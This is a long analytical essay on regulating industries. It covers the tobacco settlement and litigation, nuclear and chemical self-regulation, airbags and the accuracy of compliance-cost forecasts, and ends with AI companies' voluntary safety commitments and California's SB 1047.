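In November 1998, 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest cigarette companies. The other four states had already settled separately. The 46 states dropped their claims, and in return the companies promised about $206 billion over 25 years and further payments after that. The companies also gave up billboards, cartoon characters and most branded merchandise. They had to pay for a foundation to discourage young people from smoking and close the Council for Tobacco Research and two other industry bodies, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* notes.

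The companies raised the price of a pack by 45 cents. Americans were buying roughly 23 billion packs a year, so the increase brought in about $10 billion a year. That was more than the average annual payment, so smokers in effect paid for the settlement. The payments depended on how many cigarettes the companies sold, which gave the states a financial interest in continued smoking. States spent only a small part of the money on reducing smoking. They also passed laws requiring cigarette companies outside the agreement to set aside similar sums, which protected the large companies from cheaper rivals.

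### Judge Kessler's findings

The federal government sued the companies in 1999 under a racketeering law written for organised crime. It first sought $280 billion of their past profits, but in 2005 an appeals court ruled that the law did not allow this. Government lawyers then asked for $130 billion for programmes to help smokers quit, and later cut this to $14.5 billion, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*.

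Discovery had its limits here too. The Justice Department's history of the case lists a 2004 ruling by Judge Gladys Kessler that eleven of Philip Morris's most senior executives and officers had failed to preserve emails as she had ordered. She fined the company $2.75 million.

Kessler's opinion of more than 1,700 pages in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2006) decided the case in August 2006. She found that the companies had conspired to deceive the public about disease, addiction and their marketing to young people, and that the conspiracy began at the Plaza Hotel meeting. She also found that they sold "light" cigarettes as less harmful while knowing that smokers inhaled more deeply to make up for the lost nicotine. An anti-smoking lawyer told CNN Money (2006) that about 80 per cent of American smokers smoked such cigarettes.

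Kessler banned terms such as "light" and ordered the companies to publish corrections. CSP Daily News' *Cigarette Makers Lose Lawsuit* reported that she concluded she had no power to make them pay for programmes to help smokers quit. Appeals courts upheld most of her decision, but the companies disputed the wording of the corrections for so long that the first ones did not appear until November 2017.

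### Why Philip Morris supported the 2009 law

The FDA tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996, but in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Congress had not given it the authority. Congress gave it that authority in June 2009 with the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. The Act lets the FDA set standards for cigarettes and requires companies to get its approval for new products, but it does not let the FDA ban cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero. It also gave the states back some power over cigarette advertising.

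Philip Morris, whose parent company is now called Altria, had supported FDA regulation for almost a decade. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone studied its internal papers and concluded in 2005 that it hoped regulation would improve its reputation and make its business more predictable. R. J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed the bill, which opponents nicknamed the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Philip Morris sold about half of all American cigarettes, and its rivals argued that they could not win over its customers if they could hardly advertise and needed approval for new products, while products already on sale in February 2007 could stay.

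Some health advocates agreed with the rivals and added that smokers might think cigarettes were safer if the FDA regulated them. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which had negotiated over the bill with Philip Morris, thought these drawbacks were worth accepting to get a regulator at all. Philip Morris's market share stayed close to half for the next decade, as its rivals had predicted, though the law may not have been the reason.

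Altria is now among those challenging the law. In September 2026 it sued the FDA, complaining that the agency misses its 180-day deadline for reviewing new products while unauthorised ones gain customers (Tobacco Reporter, 2026, *Altria Sues FDA Over Product Review System*). The FDA had already begun to relax its policy. *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* (Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice, 2026) cites current and former officials who thought looser rules could bring hundreds more vapes and nicotine pouches onto the market. In October a Texas court paused a suit by an Altria vaping subsidiary because the FDA was working to replace the review system (Capriel, 2026, *Vape Cos. FDA Suit On Hold As Agency Reviews Policy*).

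### Seventeen years without graphic warnings

Under the 2009 Act, the FDA also had to require colour pictures of smoking's effects alongside nine new written warnings. The agency issued a rule in 2011, but an appeals court struck it down the next year on free-speech grounds because the FDA had not shown that the pictures would reduce smoking. Health groups sued over the delay that followed, and in 2018 a judge agreed that the delay was unreasonable, as ACS CAN's *Defending Graphic Warnings on Cigarette Packs and Ads* (2025) recounts.

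The FDA tried again in 2020, this time to improve public understanding of the risks. It kept only two of Congress's nine warnings and wrote nine of its own, mostly about what its *Cigarette Labeling and Health Warning Requirements* calls "lesser-known" harms, such as blindness and diabetes. In 2024 the federal appeals court for Texas rejected the companies' free-speech argument, but on 18 August 2026 it kept the rule on hold because Congress had listed nine warnings and the FDA had required eleven.

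A judge in Georgia had already struck down the rule in August 2025. She found that the FDA had not released the raw data from its studies, so the companies could not properly comment on them (Bloomberg Law, *FDA's Cigarette Labeling Regulations Vacated by Georgia Judge*, 2025). She rejected their other arguments, including those about the agency's authority. The government has appealed, and in April 2026 Philip Morris asked the appeals court to uphold her decision (Caulder, 2026, *Philip Morris Urges 11th Circ. To Affirm FDA Rule Toss*).

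These cases gave the companies years of delay, but the FDA made the delay easier to win. It could have used the nine warnings Congress wrote and published its data. Even if the FDA wins both cases, the warnings cannot take effect until 15 months after it issues the necessary rules, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Postponement of FDA's Cigarette Graphic Health Warning Rule* (2026). Until then, packs carry the written warnings that Congress chose in 1984.

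### Smoking rates and the effect of the lawsuits

The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42 per cent in 1965 to 11 or 12 per cent by 2022, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Judge strikes down FDA cigarette labeling rules*. The rate had already fallen to about 25 per cent by 1990, before the leaks and the state lawsuits. Health warnings, taxes and limits on smoking in public places better explain that part of the decline.

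The lawsuits probably contributed more after 1998, mainly by making cigarettes more expensive. A pack cost a little over $2 at the time, so an extra 45 cents raised the price by about 20 per cent. Economists commonly estimate that a 10 per cent increase in price reduces consumption by about 4 per cent, which implies a fall of about 8 per cent. A cigarette tax of the same size would have had a similar effect.

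The foundation created by the settlement also ran advertisements aimed at teenagers. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues compared areas where the advertisements appeared more often with areas where they appeared less often. They estimated that the campaign accounted for about 22 per cent of the fall in smoking among school students between 1999 and 2002. The rate fell from 25.3 to 18 per cent, so the campaign's share was about 1.6 percentage points.

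Britain had no comparable settlement, but smoking there fell from about 45 per cent of adults in 1974 to 13 per cent in 2022, after tax rises, advertising bans and smoke-free laws. A country could therefore greatly reduce smoking without suing the companies, although British campaigners used documents that American courts had released.

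## Self-regulation: nuclear operators and chemical makers

In 1954 the cigarette companies promised to put their customers' health first, but nobody outside the industry could check whether they did. The New York Stock Exchange had rules for its members but missed years of theft by a former president. After disasters in 1979 and 1984, American nuclear operators and chemical makers set up more elaborate self-regulation. The nuclear operators' version seems to have worked, but the chemical makers' did not reduce pollution. The comparison matters for AI companies, which have also made voluntary safety commitments.

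### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission recommended strict government standards, but it also told the industry to set and police its own. That December, nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that runs an American nuclear plant joined.

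The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. There were then 26 companies running 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. About a third of an inspection team worked permanently for INPO, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other nuclear companies who joined only for that inspection. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks at the site. It also assessed the plant's operators in a simulator. INPO paid salaries comparable to the industry's, so it could hire staff who knew as much as the people they inspected.

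INPO graded each site from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40 per cent of the grades were 1s, and 10 to 15 per cent were 3s or 4s. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant the plant should shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

The grades also affected insurance premiums, because the operators' mutual insurer could see them and charged highly rated plants less. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would risk losing its cover. None had left. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, inspected plants itself and could close them. INPO met the NRC four times a year and notified it of serious problems at particular plants.

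### Peach Bottom

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees gave the first detailed account of INPO and considered it a success. The best-known example of INPO's influence is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which Philadelphia Electric ran.

In December 1984 INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, according to the *Peach Bottom chronology* compiled by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. About a year later INPO's president, Zack Pate, told the company running the plant that its standards were "unacceptably low". In June 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) fined the company $200,000 and criticised the operators' "generally complacent attitude". The problems continued despite INPO's private warnings and the fine, and on 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because employees had been sleeping on the job.

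The oil spill commission wrote that INPO's concerns prompted this order. But Stello (1988), who headed the NRC's staff, wrote in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* that the agency acted after its own investigators had confirmed information about the plant.

INPO's influence is clearer after the shutdown, when the company needed the NRC's permission to restart. An industry panel convened by INPO condemned the company's recovery plan. In January 1988 Pate wrote that the plant was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", according to Three Mile Island Alert. The company's president, John Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January, commenting that it raised "no new substantive issues". Austin resigned five days later. INPO had known of the plant's decline for more than two years before the NRC closed it, but its criticism forced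 out the company's leaders only after the closure.

### Better performance and secret grades

INPO's president in 2010, James Ellis, told the oil spill commission that nuclear plants had improved on almost every measure. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports his figures. A typical American reactor produced about 63 per cent of its maximum possible annual output in the 1980s and about 91 per cent in 2010. The average reactor went from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none. Workers' routine exposure to radiation fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

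These are large improvements, but they do not show how much INPO contributed. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Every operator joined INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members. The figures are also little help in judging the risk of rare, severe accidents. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had built up for years, and both INPO and the NRC had missed it.

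INPO shows a plant's assessment only to the company's chief executive and the site's managers, though it reads the grades out to the other chief executives. When it shares a lesson with other plants, it removes the site's name. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked the NRC for a set of INPO reports on safety incidents. The NRC refused, and the group sued. INPO argued that plant employees would speak less openly if their comments might become public, much as pilots had been reluctant to report their mistakes to the FAA.

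After eight years the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the NRC in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992). The majority held that the government could withhold information that was supplied voluntarily if the supplier would not normally publish it. Four of the eleven judges dissented. An earlier panel of the court had pointed out that the NRC could order its licensees to hand over the reports.

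The argument about openness is reasonable, but the secrecy prevents the public from checking whether INPO grades plants too generously. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants without enough rigour, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. Aviation also protects pilots' reports, but its investigators publish what they learn about crashes.

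### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical makers launched a programme called Responsible Care the next year. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The companies had a public image to repair. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent.

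The American programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that the codes did not specify how much a company had to achieve. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", for example, but a company could meet it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

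### Members' pollution and accidents

Andrew King and Michael Lenox could test Responsible Care because American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. They studied 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity, then compared them with the level expected for its size and type of production. In 1990, 130 of the companies belonged to the programme. These companies tended to be large and well known, and to pollute more than similar companies.

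The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report great progress. But King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly than non-members. When they adjusted for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That method relies on the few companies that joined or left during the study, so it could easily miss a real effect. They concluded that the programme had not made members improve faster, but were less sure that it had slowed them down.

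Because companies chose whether to join, those with the hardest pollution problems may have joined to get help, in which case slow progress would not show that the programme had failed. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger separated the effect of membership from the reasons for joining by using differences in the pressure to clean up a company's other plants. If local officials press a company to clean up its plant in New Jersey, the company will find it cheaper to meet Responsible Care's standards and may be more likely to join, but the pressure should not directly change emissions at its plant in Louisiana. The method assumes that what the company learns in New Jersey does not make it much cheaper to clean up in Louisiana.

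Their final results, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership of Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Average pollution was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of average reductions. In an earlier draft covering 2,735 plants, most tests had shown no average effect, and a few had shown an increase of 7 to 9 per cent. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased pollution.

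The programme seems to have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership improved safety. This may be because an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its workers, while routine emissions mostly harm people outside the plant. Managers may therefore already want to prevent explosions and find other companies' advice useful.

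### Outside certification

When Lenox presented further results in 2002, the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, replied that they described an outdated programme. It said a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, members had to have outside auditors certify both their headquarters and their plants. According to Quality Digest, they also had to report their performance to the association, which published it.

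Critics had asked for independent checks, but these produced no clear improvement. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* compares 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and finds no statistically detectable average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents either. Certification may have had effects too small for these studies to detect.

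More likely, the auditors checked the wrong thing. The American Chemistry Council's *Management System Certification* describes a management system as a set of policies and procedures, and companies certify that theirs meets the programme's requirements. A plant can have a good procedure for reviewing its emissions every year and still emit as much as before. INPO's inspectors read procedures too, but they also watch people work and grade the result.

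### Why INPO had more power over its members

In both the nuclear and chemical industries, one company's failures hurt the others. Polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another. But the chemical makers were mainly trying to protect their reputation. King and Lenox note that a trade association can do that by changing public opinion without changing its members' emissions. Membership could also make a dirty company look clean. Better publicity was less useful to nuclear operators, because another meltdown could have closed plants across the country.

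Chemical companies also had less to lose by ignoring the programme. An expelled company could still sell chemicals, and antitrust law limits the penalties competitors can impose on one another. A nuclear operator that left INPO could lose its insurance. The oil spill commission cites research that attributes Responsible Care's success to peer pressure among executives, but the emissions data suggest that this pressure was not enough. Nuclear executives also put pressure on one another, but they discussed grades from INPO's inspectors, whereas chemical executives had only their companies' self-assessments.

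Government regulators also supported the two programmes differently. King and Lenox borrow Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The NRC could shut a plant it considered unsafe, so operators had good reason to fix problems that INPO might report to it. The Environmental Protection Agency could enforce pollution law, but it could not enforce Responsible Care's promises to reduce pollution by more than the law required.

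### Were nuclear operators a special case?

Nuclear operators also had advantages unrelated to INPO's design. There were few of them, and in INPO's early years most were local monopolies that could pass approved costs on to customers and share safety methods without helping a competitor. A chemical company that spent more than its rivals on reducing pollution might lose sales to them.

These advantages existed before Three Mile Island, however, when by Rees's account each operator behaved like an "independent barony". They led to serious self-regulation only after the accident showed operators that they depended on one another. From the late 1990s many states opened electricity generation to competition, and many reactors had to sell power at market prices. INPO survived the change, and the good results Ellis reported came afterwards. But a reactor earns money only while it runs, so its owner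 also had a commercial reason to prevent breakdowns.

Electric utilities, many of them also local monopolies, opposed federal and state rules on the toxic coal ash from their power stations and offered a voluntary plan instead. The Environmental Protection Agency then held back from regulating the ash. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water. Being a protected monopoly was clearly not enough to make self-regulation reliable, though one failure does not show that every utility neglected its ash. The small number of nuclear operators and their secure revenue probably made the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations easier to establish, while its inspections and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to close plants gave companies stronger reasons to act on the institute's findings.

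The oil spill commission thought drilling companies could copy much of INPO, but expected them to find it harder than nuclear operators had. Oil companies were more varied, used different technologies, and feared that inspectors borrowed from competitors would learn their secrets. The commission also insisted that any new safety body stay separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobbying group, which had a record of opposing stricter safety rules. In 2011 the institute created the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation.

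## Were the industries' warnings right? Airbags and compliance costs

Companies in most of the industries described so far warned that new rules would cost too much or do harm. Few people checked these warnings once the rules were in force. The warnings about airbags and vinyl chloride can be compared with what happened, and researchers have compared forecast and actual costs for several dozen other rules.

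### Twenty years of argument over airbags

In 1965 Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* accused car makers of neglecting safety. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president apologised at a Senate hearing in March 1966. That September Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the federal government set binding safety standards for new cars. Early standards required seat belts, but few Americans wore them. The Department of Transportation therefore turned to "passive restraints", either airbags or belts that closed automatically, which protect people without any action on their part. In 1970 the department ordered car makers to install them from 1973.

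On 27 April 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca, the chairman and president of Ford, met President Nixon in the Oval Office. Nixon's taping system recorded Iacocca complaining that safety rules were killing their business. White House staff then pressed the department to postpone the requirement. The department gave car makers until August 1975 and in the meantime let them fit an interlock, which stopped a car from starting until the people in front buckled their belts. Americans bought a record number of cars in 1973, so the safety rules already in force had not killed the business.

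Drivers hated the interlock, and in 1974 Congress barred the department from requiring it. General Motors sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags before it stopped offering them in 1976. Critics said the company had hardly tried to sell them, but the car makers had some reason to doubt that customers wanted more safety equipment.

One transportation secretary dropped the requirement for passive restraints in 1976, and his successor restored it in 1977. The Reagan administration repealed it in October 1981. By then car makers planned to comply almost entirely with automatic belts, which were cheaper than airbags but could be detached by owners. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the department's safety agency, said that because of this choice it could no longer be sure the rule would save enough lives to justify its cost of about $1 billion.

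State Farm and other insurers, which pay for crash injuries, sued. In June 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the repeal was arbitrary. All nine justices agreed that if detachable belts were the problem, NHTSA should have considered requiring airbags. Justice Byron White wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag and lost".

In 1984 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole ordered car makers to phase in passive restraints, starting with the 1987 models, unless states with two-thirds of the population passed laws requiring seat belt use. Car makers then funded a campaign for such laws. Many states passed them, but too few of the laws met Dole's conditions to cancel the requirement. In 1991 Congress required airbags for the driver and front passenger in all new cars by the 1998 models. Chrysler, which Iacocca now ran, was already advertising airbags.

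### What airbags cost, and whom they saved and killed

In 1984 the department estimated that a pair of front airbags would add about $320 to the price of a car, while car makers said around $800. Most estimates from the 1990s put the cost at about $400, which, adjusted for inflation, is somewhat less than the department's forecast and far less than the car makers'.

The regulators were too optimistic about the benefits. In 1977 NHTSA estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. It later calculated that front airbags saved about 2,800 lives in 2017 and about 50,000 between 1987 and 2017. Much of the gap arose because seat belt use rose from about one American in seven in the early 1980s to about nine in ten by 2017, so belts saved many people whom NHTSA had expected passive restraints to save. But airbags also worked less well than regulators expected. In 1984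 they thought an airbag alone would reduce the risk of death by 20 to 40 per cent. In later crash records, the reduction was about 14 per cent for drivers without belts.

The industry's most serious warning concerned children. From the early 1970s, car makers' engineers told regulators that an airbag could injure a child who was close to the dashboard when it opened. The federal test made this danger worse. It required an airbag to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30-mile-an-hour crash, so the airbag had to inflate very fast and with great force.

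Early airbags saved far more people than they killed, but NHTSA's investigators attributed more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to front airbags that opened in low-speed crashes. Most of the dead were passengers, and more than 90 per cent of those passengers were children or infants. Small adults who sat close to the steering wheel were also at risk. In 1997 Elisa Braver and colleagues found that children under ten in the front seat were about a third more likely to die in a frontal crash if the car had a passenger airbag.

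NHTSA let car makers install less forceful airbags from 1997 and urged parents to put children in the back. In 2000 it added tests with dummies the size of children and small women. Nearly 90 per cent of the deaths caused by airbags were in vehicles made before 1998. The car makers had been right about the danger, but the solution was a less forceful airbag and a better test. Requiring airbags earlier might have saved more adults, but it could also have killed more children if regulators had kept the same test.

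### Vinyl chloride

Factories turn vinyl chloride, a gas, into PVC plastic. In January 1974 the chemical maker B. F. Goodrich reported that several employees had died of a rare liver cancer. That October the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets federal workplace rules, cut the permitted exposure from 500 parts per million to 1, averaged over a shift. *Society of the Plastics Indus. v. OSHA* (1975), a summary from the Environmental Law Reporter, cites 13 worker deaths and studies that found cancer in rats at 50 parts per million.

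Manufacturers said they could not get below 10 parts per million. They argued that workers would have to wear respirators all day, which would make the plants unsafe to run. A study for their trade association estimated that a shutdown of the industry would eliminate up to 2.2 million jobs and $90 billion in production. OSHA's own consultant also doubted that plants could meet the limit and estimated the cost of compliance at about $1 billion.

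The manufacturers sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the limit in January 1975. The judges focused on the danger to workers and dealt "almost cursorily" with whether the industry could comply, according to ELR's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld*.

The plants complied within 18 months. *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes how they did it. They stopped leaks, improved ventilation, redesigned reactors and automated some of the work. Within a year of the rule, they also had a new commercial process called "stripping", which removed leftover gas from the plastic and improved production.

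A later survey of the companies put their total spending at $228 million to $278 million, about a quarter of the consultant's estimate. Costs rose and the industry lost some production capacity, but it showed little sign of financial strain. The $90 billion figure was even further off because it assumed the industry would close.

### Forecasts and results for other rules

The Office of Technology Assessment examined eight OSHA rules, mostly controversial ones, and looked closely at the industries they affected most. The table shows five of the rules. The forecasts are OSHA's, except the one for vinyl chloride, which is from OSHA's consultant. Each row uses prices from a single year, but the year differs between rows.

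| Rule and industry | Forecast cost | Actual cost | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 (plastics) | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million | Plants adapted more cheaply than expected |
| Cotton dust, 1978 (textiles) | $280.3 million a year | $82.8 million a year | Mills were already replacing old machines |
| Lead, 1978 (recycling smelters) | $150 million in equipment | At most $20 million | Most smelters did not meet the limit |
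| Ethylene oxide, 1984 (hospitals) | $23.7 million a year | Slightly more | Some hospitals did more than the rule required |
| Formaldehyde, 1987 (foundries) | $11.4 million a year | $6 million a year | Foundries switched to safer resins |

The lead standard cost little because most smelters did not make the changes OSHA had expected. OSHA had thought they would rebuild with new technology, as the plastics plants had. But the only American smelter that used the new furnace design went bankrupt, and most of the others relied on respirators and better hygiene. In 1994 most plants still exceeded even the old limit, which was four times as high as the new one.

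Another of the eight rules shows how an outside check can backfire. In 1988 OSHA allowed factories to trigger power presses with electronic sensors, a method that had improved both safety and productivity in Western Europe. But it required an outside organisation to certify the equipment periodically. By 1994 hardly any American factory had installed the sensors, and the office considered the certification requirement a serious obstacle.

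In *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) studied a larger sample of 28 rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety. Agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for 3. The remaining forecasts were roughly accurate or impossible to judge. A 1999 draft of the paper, covering 25 rules, counted a forecast as accurate if the result was within 25 per cent of it.

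This is weaker evidence against companies than it may seem, because Harrington and colleagues tested only the agencies' forecasts. The 1999 draft describes two studies that also looked at industry forecasts. In 1980 the consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett found that the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) forecasts of spending on equipment ranged from 26 per cent too low to 156 per cent too high, and that industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. But the firm compared whole industries, so it could not tell which rule had caused the spending. In 1997 Eban Goodstein and Hart Hodges found that most of a dozen rules had cost less than expected. But they mixed industry and government forecasts, and sometimes compared a forecast with a later forecast instead of actual spending.

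Later reviews are less favourable to regulators. In 2005 the White House budget office examined 47 federal rules and found that agencies had overstated the ratio of benefits to costs for 22 of them and understated it for 14. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011), a working paper by an EPA economist, argues that frequent overestimates of cost do not prove that agencies are biased. If an agency forecast a cost of $100 million for each of ten rules, and eight cost $75 million while two cost $200 million, its forecasts would be too high for eight of the rules but correct in total.

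### Why the forecasts were wrong

Invention explains many of the overestimates. Before Congress limited sulphur dioxide from power stations in 1990, some industry forecasts put the cost at up to $1,500 per ton. By 1999 power companies could buy permits to emit a ton for about $150. Scrubbers removed more of the gas than engineers had expected, and railway deregulation made low-sulphur coal cheaper to transport. Cheaper transport would have reduced emissions by about two million tons even without the law, so regulation did not produce all of the savings.

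Regulators have difficulty accounting for future inventions when they estimate what a rule will cost. OSHA has to show a court that an industry can comply, and existing equipment is safer evidence than equipment that nobody has built, so its estimate is often close to the most that the rule could cost. Companies may also quote the price of equipment already on the market, because they have little reason to pay engineers to find the cheapest way to comply before a rule is final.

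Companies also have a reason to exaggerate, and agencies depend on them for much of their data. *Do Regulatory Agencies Overestimate the Compliance Costs of Their Regulations?*, a paper submitted to the White House budget office, lists self-reporting as one source of inflated estimates. Companies complain loudly when an agency's estimate is too low, but nobody has as strong a reason to complain when it is too high. Exaggeration is usually hard to tell from ignorance, because both produce high estimates. In one case, a limit on a chemical in beef was expected to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. Farmers changed their methods after the limit took effect and destroyed three.

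Incomplete compliance also makes rules look cheap. For EPA and OSHA rules, Harrington and colleagues found that forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution removed were too low about as often as they were too high. Total costs were often below forecast because companies removed less pollution than planned, as happened with lead and with OSHA's 1976 rule on coke ovens. Under taxes and tradable permits, however, removing pollution consistently cost less than expected.

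A company can also delay a rule by warning that compliance will be too expensive, then use the extra time to find a cheaper way to comply. The low final cost makes the warning look false, but immediate compliance might have cost nearly as much as the company predicted.

Agencies have also underestimated costs. A rule requiring a third brake lamp on cars cost about twice the forecast, and section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act cost companies many times what the SEC had estimated. The studies also leave out some costs, such as managers' time and products that companies never developed because of a rule. These costs may be small when a rule requires a ventilation system, but they matter more when it restricts an entire new technology.

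### Britain's Locomotive Acts

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited steam-powered road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Each vehicle needed a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026) traces the history of the law and its repeal.

Parliament had real dangers in mind. Some traction engines weighed 12 to 14 tons, and a member described machines nine feet wide on roads only twelve feet wide. Fatal accidents had already happened. But carriage operators and railway companies also lobbied for the limits because steam vehicles threatened their trade. Their campaign is closer to Stigler's theory than to industry resistance, since they wanted the state to hold back a competitor.

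At least one member, Acton Ayrton, warned the Commons that slow engines would obstruct other traffic more, and said that ten miles an hour might be better than two in London. The law caused a worse problem after German engineers built light petrol cars in the 1880s, because it treated a one-ton car like a 14-ton traction engine. An 1878 act had dropped the flag requirement, but someone still had to walk ahead. Parliament did not exempt light vehicles from that rule until 1896, when it also raised the speed limit to 14 miles an hour.

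Many writers say that these laws cost Britain its early lead in cars, but Lindsey does not try to prove it. The laws clearly made cars almost useless on British roads for about a decade after practical cars existed. The lasting damage is less certain, because by the 1930s Britain made more cars than any other country in Europe. The drug lag after 1962 is similarly hard to measure, because nobody can observe how many medicines would have reached patients under a different law.

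## AI companies and oversight, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. Few of the industries described so far had asked for a regulator, although aviation had in the 1920s. Since Altman's testimony, frontier AI developers have supported some bills, fought others and asked Congress to override state laws. They have also opposed one another, sometimes over the same bill.

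### Voluntary commitments and a "nascent" science

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House they would test their models for serious risks before release. Several developers then published safety frameworks. Under a typical framework, if tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company adds specific safeguards. The company chooses the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the framework, much as chemical makers assessed themselves in the early years of Responsible Care. Government institutes also test some models, but the British institute often does not publish its findings, as Yew and Judge (2025) note in *Anti-Regulatory AI*.

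Yew and Judge argue that companies use this testing to steer governments towards voluntary standards. Developers describe their tests as rigorous when defending their own frameworks, but call the science "nascent" when arguing against binding rules. Both claims can be true, since a test may be good enough to make a company cautious but too crude to justify a fine. Yew and Judge's point is that a government that waits for the science to mature leaves the companies in charge until then. They do not claim that the tests fail to protect anyone.

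For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 of them, experts named agenda-setting as an important way for companies to influence policy. They cited claims that regulation would help China win an arms race, and voluntary frameworks that legislators might adopt as a model. Most were more worried about weak rules than about rules that shut out competitors. Most also thought companies had not yet captured American AI policy, although industry employed 85 per cent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023.

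### California's SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California legislature in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. By July the bill required developers to write a safety plan and to test for "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. It also required them to be able to shut a model down and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would write guidance, and the state could seek large penalties before any harm occurred.

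Anthropic refused to support this version. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so officials might require the wrong ones. Under its proposal, companies would decide what went into their plans, and the state could act before a catastrophe only if a company failed to publish or follow its plan, lied about it, or created an imminent danger. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability. Anthropic also asked legislators to drop the new agency, narrow whistleblower protections and allow 15 days to report incidents.

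The worry about requiring the wrong precautions was reasonable, because the federal airbag test had made airbags more dangerous to children. But liability is a weak deterrent against the largest disasters, because a company worth $20 billion cannot pay for $200 billion of damage.

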